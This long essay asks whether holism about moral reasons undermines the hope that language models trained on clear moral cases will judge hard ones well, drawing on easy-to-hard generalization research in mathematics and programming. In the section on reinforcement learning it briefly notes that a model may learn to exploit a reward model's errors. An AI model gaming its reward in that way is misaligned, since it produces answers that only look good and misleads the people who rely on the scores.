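# Holism about moral reasons and generalization from easy cases to hard ones

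## The question and the argument behind it

Easy-to-hard generalization is a machine-learning model's performance on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Language models often generalize well in this way in mathematics and programming. Holism about reasons is the thesis in moral philosophy that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. Jonathan Dancy is its best-known defender. If holism is true, are there grounds to expect a model trained on clear moral cases to judge difficult ones well?

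Two pairs of cases illustrate the question, the first from arithmetic. If John goes to work five days a week for fifty weeks a year, how many days does he go to work? One multiplication gives 250. Now suppose John hires a driver. His work is 30 miles away, and the driver takes him there and back each day for $2 a mile plus a bonus of $150 a month. How much does John pay in a year? *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives this longer question as an example of a hard problem, with a written solution of eight steps. Three steps only copy a fact from the question. The other five are calculations. The first gives 250 trips a year, which is all the easy problem requires, and the rest give $120 a trip, $30,000 a year for mileage, $1,800 a year in bonuses, and $31,800 in total.

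The second pair concerns promises. Anna promises to lend Ben her van on Saturday, but doesn't, because she can't be bothered to look for the keys. Nearly everyone will call that wrong. In the harder case, Ben gets the promise out of Anna by threatening to smash her shop window. He then offers the van to his neighbour Clara, who knows nothing of the threat and cancels the removal firm she had booked. Should Anna hand over the van? Perhaps a promise made under threat isn't binding. Perhaps Clara's reliance on it gives it some force, or perhaps her predicament matters by itself and the promise is irrelevant. People who agree about the first case can disagree about the second, and they can't settle it by calculation as they can John's bill.

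### Training on labelled examples

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine which continuations are likely, and training adjusts them. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. They can then train it on labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the developers take to be correct, to make that answer more probable for that input. Hase and colleagues use "training" more loosely to include placing a few worked examples in the model's prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

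A labelled example for John's bill consists of the question and the figure $31,800, perhaps with the working. Moral examples have much the same form. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reproduces one in which a person reminds a coworker to pay for the repair after the coworker crashed into the person's car. The label has a rule of thumb (whoever crashes into someone's car should pay for the repairs) and a judgment, "You should." Developers have already trained models on large amounts of such material. Delphi, a model described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States.

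In reinforcement learning, another common method, the developer does not have to supply the answer. The model produces one itself and receives a score for it, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when an objective test can compare an answer with a definitive correct one, as with a math problem or code that either runs properly or fails. A short program can score such tasks at almost no cost and with the same result every time. No such program can tell whether a reply is helpful or a story is good, so for these tasks developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences or labels and use its scores in place of a person's. A reward model only approximates the judgments it learned from, and the model in training may learn to produce answers that exploit its errors. *What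 Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible.

Nobody has a program that returns the right answer about Anna's van, so a developer training a model's moral judgment has to rely on human labels, whether the model learns from them directly or through a reward model.

### Why train on the easy cases

People can label easy cases quickly and with few mistakes. Hard cases are more expensive to label, and the labels are less accurate. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people who had doctorates or were studying for them made errors on as many as 40 percent of sufficiently specialised physics problems, all of which had objective answers. Beyond some level of difficulty, people may be unable to provide trustworthy labels at all. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) start from this possibility in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*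 and ask whether people could supervise only the easier tasks and still get a model that excels at the harder ones. They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5, training with questions and solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. A reward model trained on the easier levels then scored attempts at the harder ones.

Training on easy cases is at least as tempting with morality. Almost any annotator can label Anna's first case, and the labels will agree. The label on the second case may depend almost entirely on which annotator gets it. A developer might reasonably prefer to collect thousands of cases like the first and hope that the model extends them correctly. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* expresses a similar hope, that future AI systems will generalize ethical judgments as well as some people do.

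For a verifiable task, researchers can test such a hope by giving the model hard problems and counting the right answers. That test is much less available for other tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is checkable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where the standard is harder to state and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on an easier substitute for such a task and trust the skill to carry over, but cannot directly measure whether it did, because that would require grading a task that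 nobody can grade reliably.

Bowkis and colleagues write about AI safety research, but the difficulty extends to moral cases in which careful judges disagree. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose understanding generalization well enough to predict it without a final test. The argument from holism leads to a discouraging prediction of this kind.

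### Reasons and verdicts

A reason, as the term is used here, is a fact that counts for or against an act. Philosophers call this a normative reason, to distinguish it from the motive on which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugar. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it. If the minister is corrupt and acts to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit explains her act but is not a reason for a minister to introduce the tax.

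A reason can count in favor of an act without settling whether anyone ought to perform it. The fact that a joke is funny may be a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a reason to keep quiet. Whether to tell it depends on how the two reasons compare. Dancy calls such reasons contributory; other writers call them "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". A feature's valence is whether it counts for the act, against it, or neither way. A verdict is the overall judgment, based on all the reasons, that an act is right, wrong or permitted.

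Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two readings of the rule "don't break your promises". On the absolute reading, every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, whatever else there may be to say for it. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise makes an act worse, but something else, such as a kind intention, may make it better, and the rule leaves open whether the act is wrong overall. Someone can easily reject the absolute rule, since most people can imagine a promise that they ought to break, and still accept the contributory one. Holism puts the contributory rule in doubt as well.

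Labels on moral examples usually give verdicts rather than reasons. This hardly matters in Anna's first case, because the broken promise is the only important feature, so a learner can infer from the verdict "wrong" that it counts against what she does. Atomists and holists about reasons disagree about what else the learner can infer. An atomist believes that a feature keeps its valence wherever it occurs, so the easy case shows something about all promises, including the one Ben got by threats. A holist believes it shows only how a broken promise counts in similar circumstances, and the threat may make Ben's circumstances relevantly different.

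### The argument in numbered premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from holism to pessimism about moral training has four premises.

1. Training on easy problems helps with hard ones in verifiable tasks because the hard problems combine simple steps, and the correctness of a step does not vary with its surroundings.
2. Moral reasons are holistic: a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.
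3. If moral reasons are holistic, the verdict in a hard moral case is not a combination of parts that a learner could have acquired from easy cases.
4. Nothing else would carry the transfer from easy moral cases to hard ones.

Conclusion: one should not expect training on clear moral cases to yield good judgment in hard ones.

Premise 1 makes one claim about the structure of problems and another about causes. To see the structural claim in a proof, suppose a puzzle gives several statements and asks what follows from them. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) explains that a model that can solve the puzzle without the last statement needs only one more step to solve the whole, which is to combine the smaller puzzle's result with that statement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the simple steps as reusable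 skills, each with a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and a hard task as a network in which one skill's output forms part of another's input. Multiplication is such a skill, since 5 times 50 is 250 whether the question is about days at work or boxes of apples. The section "How hard mathematical and coding problems are built from simple steps" examines how far real problems fit that description. The causal claim is separate, since transfer in mathematics might occur for a different reason even if the problems have exactly this structure. "Why training on easy problems helps with hard ones" examines the causal claim.

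Premise 2 is a disputed thesis in moral philosophy, and the dispute is partly about how to describe the cases. A critic can say that what counts against breaking a promise is "having promised freely", not just "having promised". Anna's second promise lacks that feature, so on the critic's description no feature has changed its valence. The section "What holism about moral reasons claims" covers the view and the replies to it.

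Premise 3 does not follow from holism alone. From the easy case, a model might learn that breaking a promise counts against an act. When it solves John's bill, the 250 days it learned to calculate go into the longer sum unchanged. In Anna's second case, it may not be able to reuse what it learned about promises, because the threat may have deprived the promise of its force. This seems to support the premise, but holism is only the claim that a feature's contribution can vary with its surroundings, and that variation can be orderly. If threats always cancel promises, for example, a model could learn that a promise counts unless someone extracted it by a threat, possibly from a few easy cases about threats. "Whether context-dependent reasons can still be combined by rule" discusses this possibility. Premise 3 also depends on the assumption that hard moral cases are hard because reasons alter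 one another's force. They might instead be hard because two unaltered reasons are closely matched, or because nobody knows the relevant facts. "What makes a moral case hard" distinguishes these sources of difficulty.

Premise 4 is easily left unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The first three premises rule out one way of generalizing from easy cases to hard ones, which is to rely on parts that make a fixed contribution. A person who meets a new kind of promise may instead compare it with promises she already understands, and judge it well without breaking it into such parts. "Learning from settled cases without exceptionless principles" examines whether a learner can do the same and what it would have to know. "Experiments on context and transfer in moral judgment" covers studies of people and models that bear on premises 3 and 4 together. "What the argument does and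 does not establish" then returns to the conclusion.

### What the conclusion is about

The conclusion concerns what to expect of a learner, and it doesn't deny that there are moral truths. Holists are not usually moral sceptics. Dancy's wider position is particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general moral principles; generalists think it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the two camps typically agree that people have moral knowledge, such as that it would be wrong to refuse directions to someone who is lost, but differ over whether such knowledge needs principles. So one can think there is a correct answer about the van, and even that a wise friend of Anna's would see it at once, but doubt that a model trained on simple cases of broken promises would find it.

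The four premises also allow that a model trained this way might judge hard cases well. They purport to show only that its success on easy cases is no good reason to predict this. They do not cover a model whose labelled examples include hard cases. Even a model whose labels all come from easy cases has encountered many hard ones in pretraining, in novels, court reports and newspaper columns where people argue about them, but those passages are not labelled to show which arguments were right.

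## How hard mathematical and coding problems are built from simple steps

The bill for John's driver takes five calculations, which don't form a single chain. The yearly mileage charge of $30,000 depends on the number of trips, 250, and the price of a trip, $120. The yearly bonus of $1,800 depends on neither, and only the final sum needs both the mileage charge and the bonus. If each calculation is drawn as a point, with an arrow to any calculation that uses its result, separate results come together at two points, the mileage charge and the final sum.

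He and colleagues call a drawing of this kind a dependency graph. Each point, or node, stands for one use of a skill, and each arrow, or edge, carries the output of one node into the input of another. No path of arrows leads back to where it began, and a single last node produces the answer. If f is the fixed function of the skill used at a node, then

input = ψ(ℓ, outputs of the nodes with arrows into this one)

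output = f(input)

Here ℓ is the information the question supplies at that step, such as the monthly bonus of $150, and ψ combines it with the earlier outputs. At the node for the mileage charge, the skill is multiplication, the inputs are 250 and 120, and the output is 30,000. A problem with such a graph has compositional structure in a strict sense, because the question, the skills and the arrows together determine the answer.

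Under this definition, whether a step is correct depends only on the skill and its input. The correct answer to 250 times 120 is therefore the same in a one-line exercise as in the bill.

The graph describes a finished solution, though, and someone who has only the question must still work out which calculations to make. This is easy for John's bill, but it may be most of the work in a proof, where the writer has to choose the useful lemmas out of many and put them in a workable order.

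### A search tree, step by step

He and colleagues illustrate the definition with a binary search tree, a way of storing numbers so that a program can find them quickly. Each number in the tree may have a left branch, which holds only smaller numbers, and a right branch, which holds only larger ones. To insert a number, the program starts at the top and goes left if the new number is smaller than the current one and right if it is larger, until it reaches an empty place.

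The task is to start with an empty tree, insert 5, 2 and 8 in that order, delete 2, insert 3, and report the result. The 5 goes at the top, the 2 to its left and the 8 to its right. Deleting the 2 leaves only the 5 and the 8. The 3 is smaller than 5, so it takes the empty place on the left. The graph is a chain of five nodes, and each node passes a whole tree to the next.

The input to the deletion step is the tree that holds 5, 2 and 8, together with the instruction to delete 2. A separate exercise could give a model the same tree and instruction. That exercise has one node and the longer task has five, but the skill and the input are identical. He and colleagues use the term "decision context" for the skills that a solver could correctly apply at a given moment, each paired with its input. An easy example and a step of a hard problem can have the same decision context, and premise 1 of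 the argument relies on such matches.

### Instructions that act differently in different states

The instruction "insert 3" puts the 3 directly below the 5 only because the 2 has gone. If the 2 were still there, the 3 would have gone below it, on its right. A sample problem in the same paper shows the effect more plainly. It starts with the list 94, 89, 79, 60, 41, 48, whose positions a program counts from 0, and the first two operations are both "delete the item at position 4". The first deletion removes 41. The 48 then moves up into position 4, so the second deletion removes it. A third would have nothing to remove, since the four remaining items occupy positions 0 to 3.

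Programmers call the values that a program holds at a given moment its state. The same line of code can do different things in different states, and nothing useful in some. In this respect it resembles a reason as holists describe it. Programs still have compositional structure, because one rule covers every case and takes the state as part of its input. For example, the rule for a line that deletes the item at position 4 of a list is to remove whatever is there and close the gap. Someone who knows this rule and can see the list can work out what the line will do in a program she has never seen.

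Premise 1 therefore needs to be read as a claim about the function from instruction and state to result. In arithmetic and programming this function stays constant, while the effect of an instruction varies with the state. Compositional structure survives this variation because a fixed rule governs it and the learner can see everything the rule takes as input. Both conditions hold for the list because the operation's designers made sure they would.

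### Training on single steps and training on chains

If an easy exercise can match a step of a hard problem exactly, one might expect a model that has mastered the exercises to solve the problem. He and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind used only single steps. For example, the model had to insert 4 at position 2 in the list 1, 2, 3 and return 1, 2, 4, 3. The other kind used chains of several operations, which the model had to carry out in order before returning the final state. Both kinds gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both ran for the same number of training steps.

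The tasks covered five ways of storing data: arrays (numbered lists), binary search trees, heaps, hashmaps and Bloom filters. A program generated the problems and computed the answers, so the labels were not in doubt. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and test problems had lengths of up to 30, where length is the size of the stored data and, for a chain, also the number of operations.

Training on single steps and training on chains both made the model better at single insertions. On the simplest chains, which consisted only of insertions, training on chains also helped, but training on single steps helped only marginally. The difference grew when the chains mixed insertions with deletions. The model trained on single steps then did little or no better on chains than the untrained model, however often the chain switched between the two operations. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct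 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

Chain training's advantage can't come only from the extra practice of having several operations in each example. The two trained models were about equally accurate on single steps of the mixed tasks, yet only the chain-trained model could do the chains.

The widest gap appeared on tasks that branch and merge. For these, the researchers used segment tree construction instead of the five data structures. A segment tree splits a list of numbers into halves, then splits each half again until only single numbers remain. For every segment, the model must record the sum, the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers, and the largest totals of runs that start at the left edge or end at the right edge. It then merges the records of neighbouring segments. In the list 1, 3, 2, −5, the best run is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, which crosses the middle. To find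 it, the model must add the best run ending at the right edge of the left half, 4, to the best run starting at the left edge of the right half, 2. It must therefore keep the left half's record available while it works on the right half.

All versions of the model were nearly perfect at splitting, summarising and merging separately. On whole trees, the model trained on single steps did little better than the untrained one, and its accuracy quickly fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

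He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, which they generated from templates. The supervised model did well on chains of the lengths it had seen and much worse on longer ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning held up better. Three years earlier, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar failure in *Faith and Fate*. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step. They argued that the model matched pieces of a calculation to pieces it had seen, so it succeeded on familiar pieces without having learned multiplication as a procedure. OpenAI has long since replaced the models they tested, but their explanation may still apply to any model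 that has seen only a narrow range of problems.

Chain training still worked when the shape of the data changed, for example to lopsided trees, but it brought only modest gains on tasks that required a skill missing from the training. In a small pilot, the researchers also trained models to answer requests by calling software functions. Again, practice on requests that needed one call did not prepare a model for requests that needed several. This pilot is weaker evidence than the rest, because a model rewarded only for single calls may learn to stop after one.

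### How errors build up over a chain

Long problems are hard partly because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it never recovers from one. It then has about an 82 percent chance of completing ten steps correctly and about a 55 percent chance of completing thirty. To have a 95 percent chance over thirty steps, it would need to get about 99.8 percent of single steps right. A near-perfect score on easy problems may therefore still be too low for hard ones.

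The same arithmetic applies to the result on segment trees. If each use of a skill counts as one step, building a tree over n numbers takes 5n − 3 steps, which is 47 for ten numbers and 147 for thirty. A model that got each step right 99 percent of the time would build the larger tree correctly only about 23 percent of the time, even if merging branches caused no extra trouble. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to the need to coordinate distant results, which is plausible, but some of it may come from the number of steps alone.

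Real errors aren't spread evenly, and the paper's theorem allows for this. Let ε be the model's error rate on single steps, averaged over the contexts that appear in single-step training. Let q(c) be the share of those training examples that have context c. For the chained task, let n(c) be the sum, over all the steps, of the probability that the model meets c at that step if it has made no mistake before. Then

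P(failure on the chained task) ≤ C × ε

where C, the coverage factor, is the largest value of n(c)/q(c) for any context c. The factor is large when the chain contains situations that are rare in the easy training examples. It can't be smaller than the number of steps in the chain (given that the model has some chance of reaching each step without a mistake), so even perfectly matched training leaves a ten-step chain with a bound of ten times ε.

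Inserting the numbers 1 to 10, in order, into an empty list shows how the bound works. This chain has ten contexts, from inserting 1 into the empty list to inserting 10 into the list 1 to 9. Suppose the training exercises cover the ten contexts equally, and the model always gets the first nine right and the last one wrong. Its error rate on single steps is 10 percent, but it fails every chain, because every chain ends with the insertion it cannot do. The coverage factor is 10, so the bound is 10 times 10 percent, or 100 percent, which equals the actual failure rate. If only 1 percent of the exercises involved the last insertion, the measured error rate would be 1 percent, the coverage factor would be 100, and the model would still fail every chain.

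For chains, a low average error on easy problems is reassuring only if the easy problems include the situations that arise inside the hard ones. When the coverage factor is large, the easy score no longer guarantees success, though the model may still succeed.

There may be no guarantee for tasks that offer a choice of steps. At the start of John's bill, a solver could begin with the number of trips, the price of a trip or the yearly bonus. Single-step exercises never offer such a choice, so this context doesn't appear in the training examples, and the theorem applies only if every context in the hard problem does. A model could be perfect on single steps and still go wrong when several are available.

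The theorem also depends on a condition that is easily confused with the constancy of the steps. He and colleagues assume that the model's chance of error is the same whenever the context is the same, whether the step stands alone or comes deep inside a long task. The definition of a skill guarantees only that the right answer is the same, not that a model is equally likely to find it when it has pages of earlier working to read through. The paper calls the resulting guarantee optimistic for this reason. Premise 1 also needs something like this second kind of constancy, which cannot be established by inspecting the problems because it is a fact about learners.

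Transfer from chains to single steps is easier to achieve. Each chain begins with a single step, and if a mistake there always ruins the answer, a model that fails 5 percent of chains can get at most 5 percent of first steps wrong. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the chain, which helps to explain why training on chains also improved performance on single steps.

### Finding the right combination

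Unlike the chains in these experiments, mathematics problems seldom come with instructions for every step. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both and could not be solved by applying one after the other. Reinforcement learning on a thousand problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, from 13 percent to above 80 percent on questions about rotated polygons. Gains on the combined problems were mostly small, around 6 percentage points, and one pair of skills showed no gain.

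That pair shows what "combining" can involve. The training problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and for the real roots of a polynomial. A test problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's are 2 and −2, so a solver who looks only for shared real roots will wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. The solver has to see that a common divisor of polynomials is a common factor, and that a factor counts even if it has no real roots. Each step of a written solution is as mechanical as John's multiplications, but neither kind of training problem includes the step of recasting the question.

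The OMEGA results therefore show that practising two techniques doesn't teach a small model when and how to adapt them to each other, not that models fail to chain steps they know. The same models did even worse on test problems that needed a different strategy from the one in training. Accuracy on these mostly stayed near zero, and on matrix-rank problems it fell by 30 points from 70 percent.

Evidence on the other side comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetical operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested them on five and six. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 75 percent of the five-number puzzles and 45 percent of the six-number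 ones, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. This measure is generous, but accuracy on five numbers also rose well above that of the untrained model.

Longer puzzles might only require more of the same steps, so Park and colleagues separately tested whether a model could learn new combinations. They removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all the four-number puzzles that extended it. The model still learned to solve these puzzles, first the three-number form and then its extensions. Before training, it could already write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle, so at least part of what it learned was when to use the form.

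Some forms of solution remained harder than others. For a solution like A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated expression that follows. When the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a four-number solution that divided one number by an expression in the other three, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when the solution divided one pair by another. For the largest model, the figures were 80 and 91 percent. Two problems with the same number of elementary steps can thus differ in difficulty because of how the steps are arranged.

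### Easy examples that already combine steps

In the data-structure experiment, the failures came after practice on isolated steps, such as inserting one number into a list. In Countdown, even the easiest training puzzle had three numbers, so it took two operations and a decision about how to join them. Both can be called "training on easy cases", but only the Countdown puzzles required combining steps, and the results were quite different. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but within the He experiment, the model trained on short chains improved on longer ones, which supports it.

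A theorem about a more abstract task shows how much intermediate examples can matter. If a model is told that a man plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, it can work out which day he plays only if it also knows that quarterbacks play football. The question supplies some of the links, and the model's parameters must hold the rest. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a formal version in which the model alternates between the two kinds of link, following k of each. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent the solution in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of k. But Wang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of learning methods that is a standard stand-in for the usual way of training networks, training on the full-length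 task alone requires an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. The partial results bear no statistical relation to the final answer, so a learner that has found some of the links gets no sign that it is on the right track.

If the training data also includes the shorter versions, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k links, the requirement grows only as a power of k. This holds whether the developer presents the versions in order of difficulty or all at once. The theorem shows that easy examples can make a hard task learnable when hard examples alone would not. It doesn't show that easy examples are enough on their own, because the mixture includes the full-length task. Training on chains alone worked for He and colleagues, probably because their model could already do many of the steps before training began.

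When problems combine cleanly, a developer can also create the intermediate examples. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this by joining existing mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The method calls this sum X, replaces a 1 in a second problem with Y, and adds the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." A solver now has to finish the first problem before starting the second. The combined problem has the same answer as the second problem, which is already known, so no one has to label it.

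One model solved 81.5 percent of a set of ordinary problems on every attempt, but only 41.4 percent of the joined ones. If each joined problem consisted of two from that set and joining them added no difficulty, the figure should have been about 66 percent (0.815 squared), so the connection itself probably caused some of the failures. Training on joined problems improved results on ordinary ones. With the same number of training problems, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 23.3 to 27.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It reached 37.9 percent when the training used more problems and moved gradually from single problems to pairs and then to triples. However, a 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than before on a test of graduate-level science.

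Premise 1 is still a fair description of the problems, but these results cast doubt on it as an explanation of the successes. All of these tasks have steps with constant right answers, including the tasks where training on easy problems failed, so something more must explain the successes. The best candidate here is that the easy problems already gave the model some practice in joining steps. The next section considers whether the results on question answering and competition mathematics fit this explanation.

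Anna's first case with the van, where only the broken promise matters, is more like inserting a single number than solving a three-number Countdown puzzle. Suppose a developer trained a model on thousands of cases like the first and found that it judged the second badly. The failure would not necessarily be due to the nature of moral reasons, as a holist might claim, because the small models in these experiments failed in much the same way on lists and trees, where every step follows a known rule.

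## Why training on easy problems helps with hard ones

Practice in joining steps plausibly explains how small models could go from three-number Countdown puzzles to longer ones. If it explains easy-to-hard generalization in general, easy training should help most when hard problems are longer chains of familiar steps, and much less when they are hard for another reason, such as requiring facts that few people know. Hase and colleagues sorted questions into easy and hard in seven ways, only one of which counts steps, so their experiments can help test this prediction.

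### Harder questions that are not longer chains

Hase and colleagues used four public question sets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for grades 3 to 8 in American schools. The researchers took high-school and college questions in mathematics and the sciences from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that each require several facts, and GSM8k has school word problems, including the one about John's driver.

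Three of the seven measures of hardness came from human judgments: the school grade, an expert's rating, and the cognitive skill involved, on a scale from remembering to evaluating. Three others were the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how little probability a group of smaller models gave to the right answer. The measures agreed only weakly, so a question could be hard by one and easy by another.

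For each measure, the researchers tested a model on the hard questions only. They compared its accuracy when it had seen no examples, easy examples and hard examples. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones provide:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Suppose a model answers 50 percent of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60 percent after hard examples and 58 percent after easy ones. The easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points gained from hard examples, so the SGR is 80 percent.

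The main results come from Llama-2-70b, an open model that Meta released in 2023, with eight or ten worked examples in its prompt.

| Questions | Measure of hardness | SGR | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | College or high school | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | Number of reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
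| GSM8k | Number of reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

All six estimates lie between 70 and 100 percent. The two lowest are for hardness measured in steps, but their margins of error are too wide to show that transfer is weaker there, and the margin for StrategyQA even includes no transfer at all. The result for school grade is much more certain. Examples from grades 3 to 5 were about as useful for grade 8 questions as examples from grade 8, although knowing that ice melts in the sun is not a step towards knowing what a catalyst does. This is enough to show that transfer does not require hard questions to be longer chains of steps.

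The step-count results also fit the pattern from Countdown. The easy GSM8k problems had two or three steps and the hard ones had six to eleven, so even the easy examples showed the model how to join steps.

Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on grade 8 examples recovered 74 percent of the gap, and training on grade 3 examples recovered 57 percent. Part of the decline may come from subject matter, since the school questions covered general science and the college ones included computer science.

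Easy data can still be the better choice when hard labels are poor. Hase and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MMLU data with deliberate labelling errors, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once about 10 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones were mislabelled, training on easy data gave better results on the hard test than training on hard data. A developer with reliable labels for Anna's first case and contested ones for her second faces a similar trade-off, although nobody knows the error rate for the second.

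### A reward model that checks each step

Sun and colleagues studied competition mathematics, where one would expect the chaining of steps to matter more. They tested Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, on 500 problems from all five levels of difficulty. After supervised training on solutions from levels 1 to 3, the 34-billion-parameter version solved 32.2 percent of the problems, against 35.4 percent after training on solutions from all levels. The 7-billion version solved 30.0 and 31.4 percent. Leaving out the solutions from levels 4 and 5 therefore lowered the scores by at most 3.2 points.

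Their main idea was that judging a solution may transfer better than producing one. The reward model they trained on the easier levels was a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step of a solution is to be correct.

To compare whole solutions, Sun and colleagues had to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose the five calculations in John's bill get scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The minimum is 0.90 and the product is about 0.80. They used the minimum when they picked the single best attempt, and the product when they took a vote among the attempts' final answers.

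Under both rules, a solution counts as right only if every step is right. A step can depend on earlier ones, because the reward model takes the earlier lines as input. For example, multiplying 250 by 120 is the right step only if those are the right numbers to multiply. But the rules also assume that facts the solution leaves out can't change whether a step is right. This is safe in mathematics, because a valid proof remains valid when someone learns another theorem.

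An argument about what to do can fail when someone adds a fact. One example is "Anna promised Ben the van. Breaking a promise counts against an act. So she should hand it over." A reward model that had learned only from easy cases might score each sentence highly, and the minimum and the product of those scores would stay high even though the argument omits Ben's threat. A developer could require a further step stating that nothing relevant is missing, but to score that step the reward model would have to judge the whole case, which the step scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

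Even in mathematics, scoring each step was not always enough. Sun and colleagues got better results from a reward model that also judged the solution as a whole when people had written the step labels, but found no significant improvement when the labels were generated automatically.

Using the reward model to choose among attempts worked well. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the 34-billion-parameter version reached 52.5 percent, and weighting votes by reward beat a simple majority by more on the harder levels. When the researchers used the reward model for reinforcement learning instead, the gains on hard problems were small. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 28.8 to 34.0 percent overall, slightly above the 33.0 percent of an earlier model trained on all levels. It rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent on levels 4 and 5. The published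 percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the model solved three more of them after reinforcement learning. With another set of training solutions, it solved seven more.

In a separate test on programming, Sun and colleagues used a reward model that judged only complete programs. With training on introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 6.0 percent of interview-level problems in a single attempt, and 10.7 percent when the reward model chose the best of 16 attempts. Some ability to recognise good work on harder problems therefore carried over, even though the reward model did not score individual steps.

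Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the similarly named weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one to see whether the strong model would do better than the weaker one. The weak labels cover hard questions but contain errors, whereas in easy-to-hard generalization the labels are reliable but cover only easy questions. Asking crowd workers to label Anna's second case, and hoping the model will judge it better than they do, would be an attempt at weak-to-strong generalization. The argument from holism does not directly concern such training, since the labels include hard cases. The section "Experiments on context and transfer in moral judgment" reports how well weak-to-strong training works on moral datasets.

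### Recombining steps or eliciting knowledge

Another explanation Hase and colleagues give for their results is that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has. Pretraining has taught the model much of what it needs to answer college questions, and a few examples, easy or hard, lead it to use that knowledge in its answers.

Llama-2-70b answered 86 percent of ARC questions correctly without examples and 92 percent with ten. On GSM8k, eight examples raised its score from 5 percent to 56 percent. Eight worked problems in a prompt are too few to teach the arithmetic in GSM8k from scratch, so the low starting score probably means that the model had much relevant skill that it did not use without examples.

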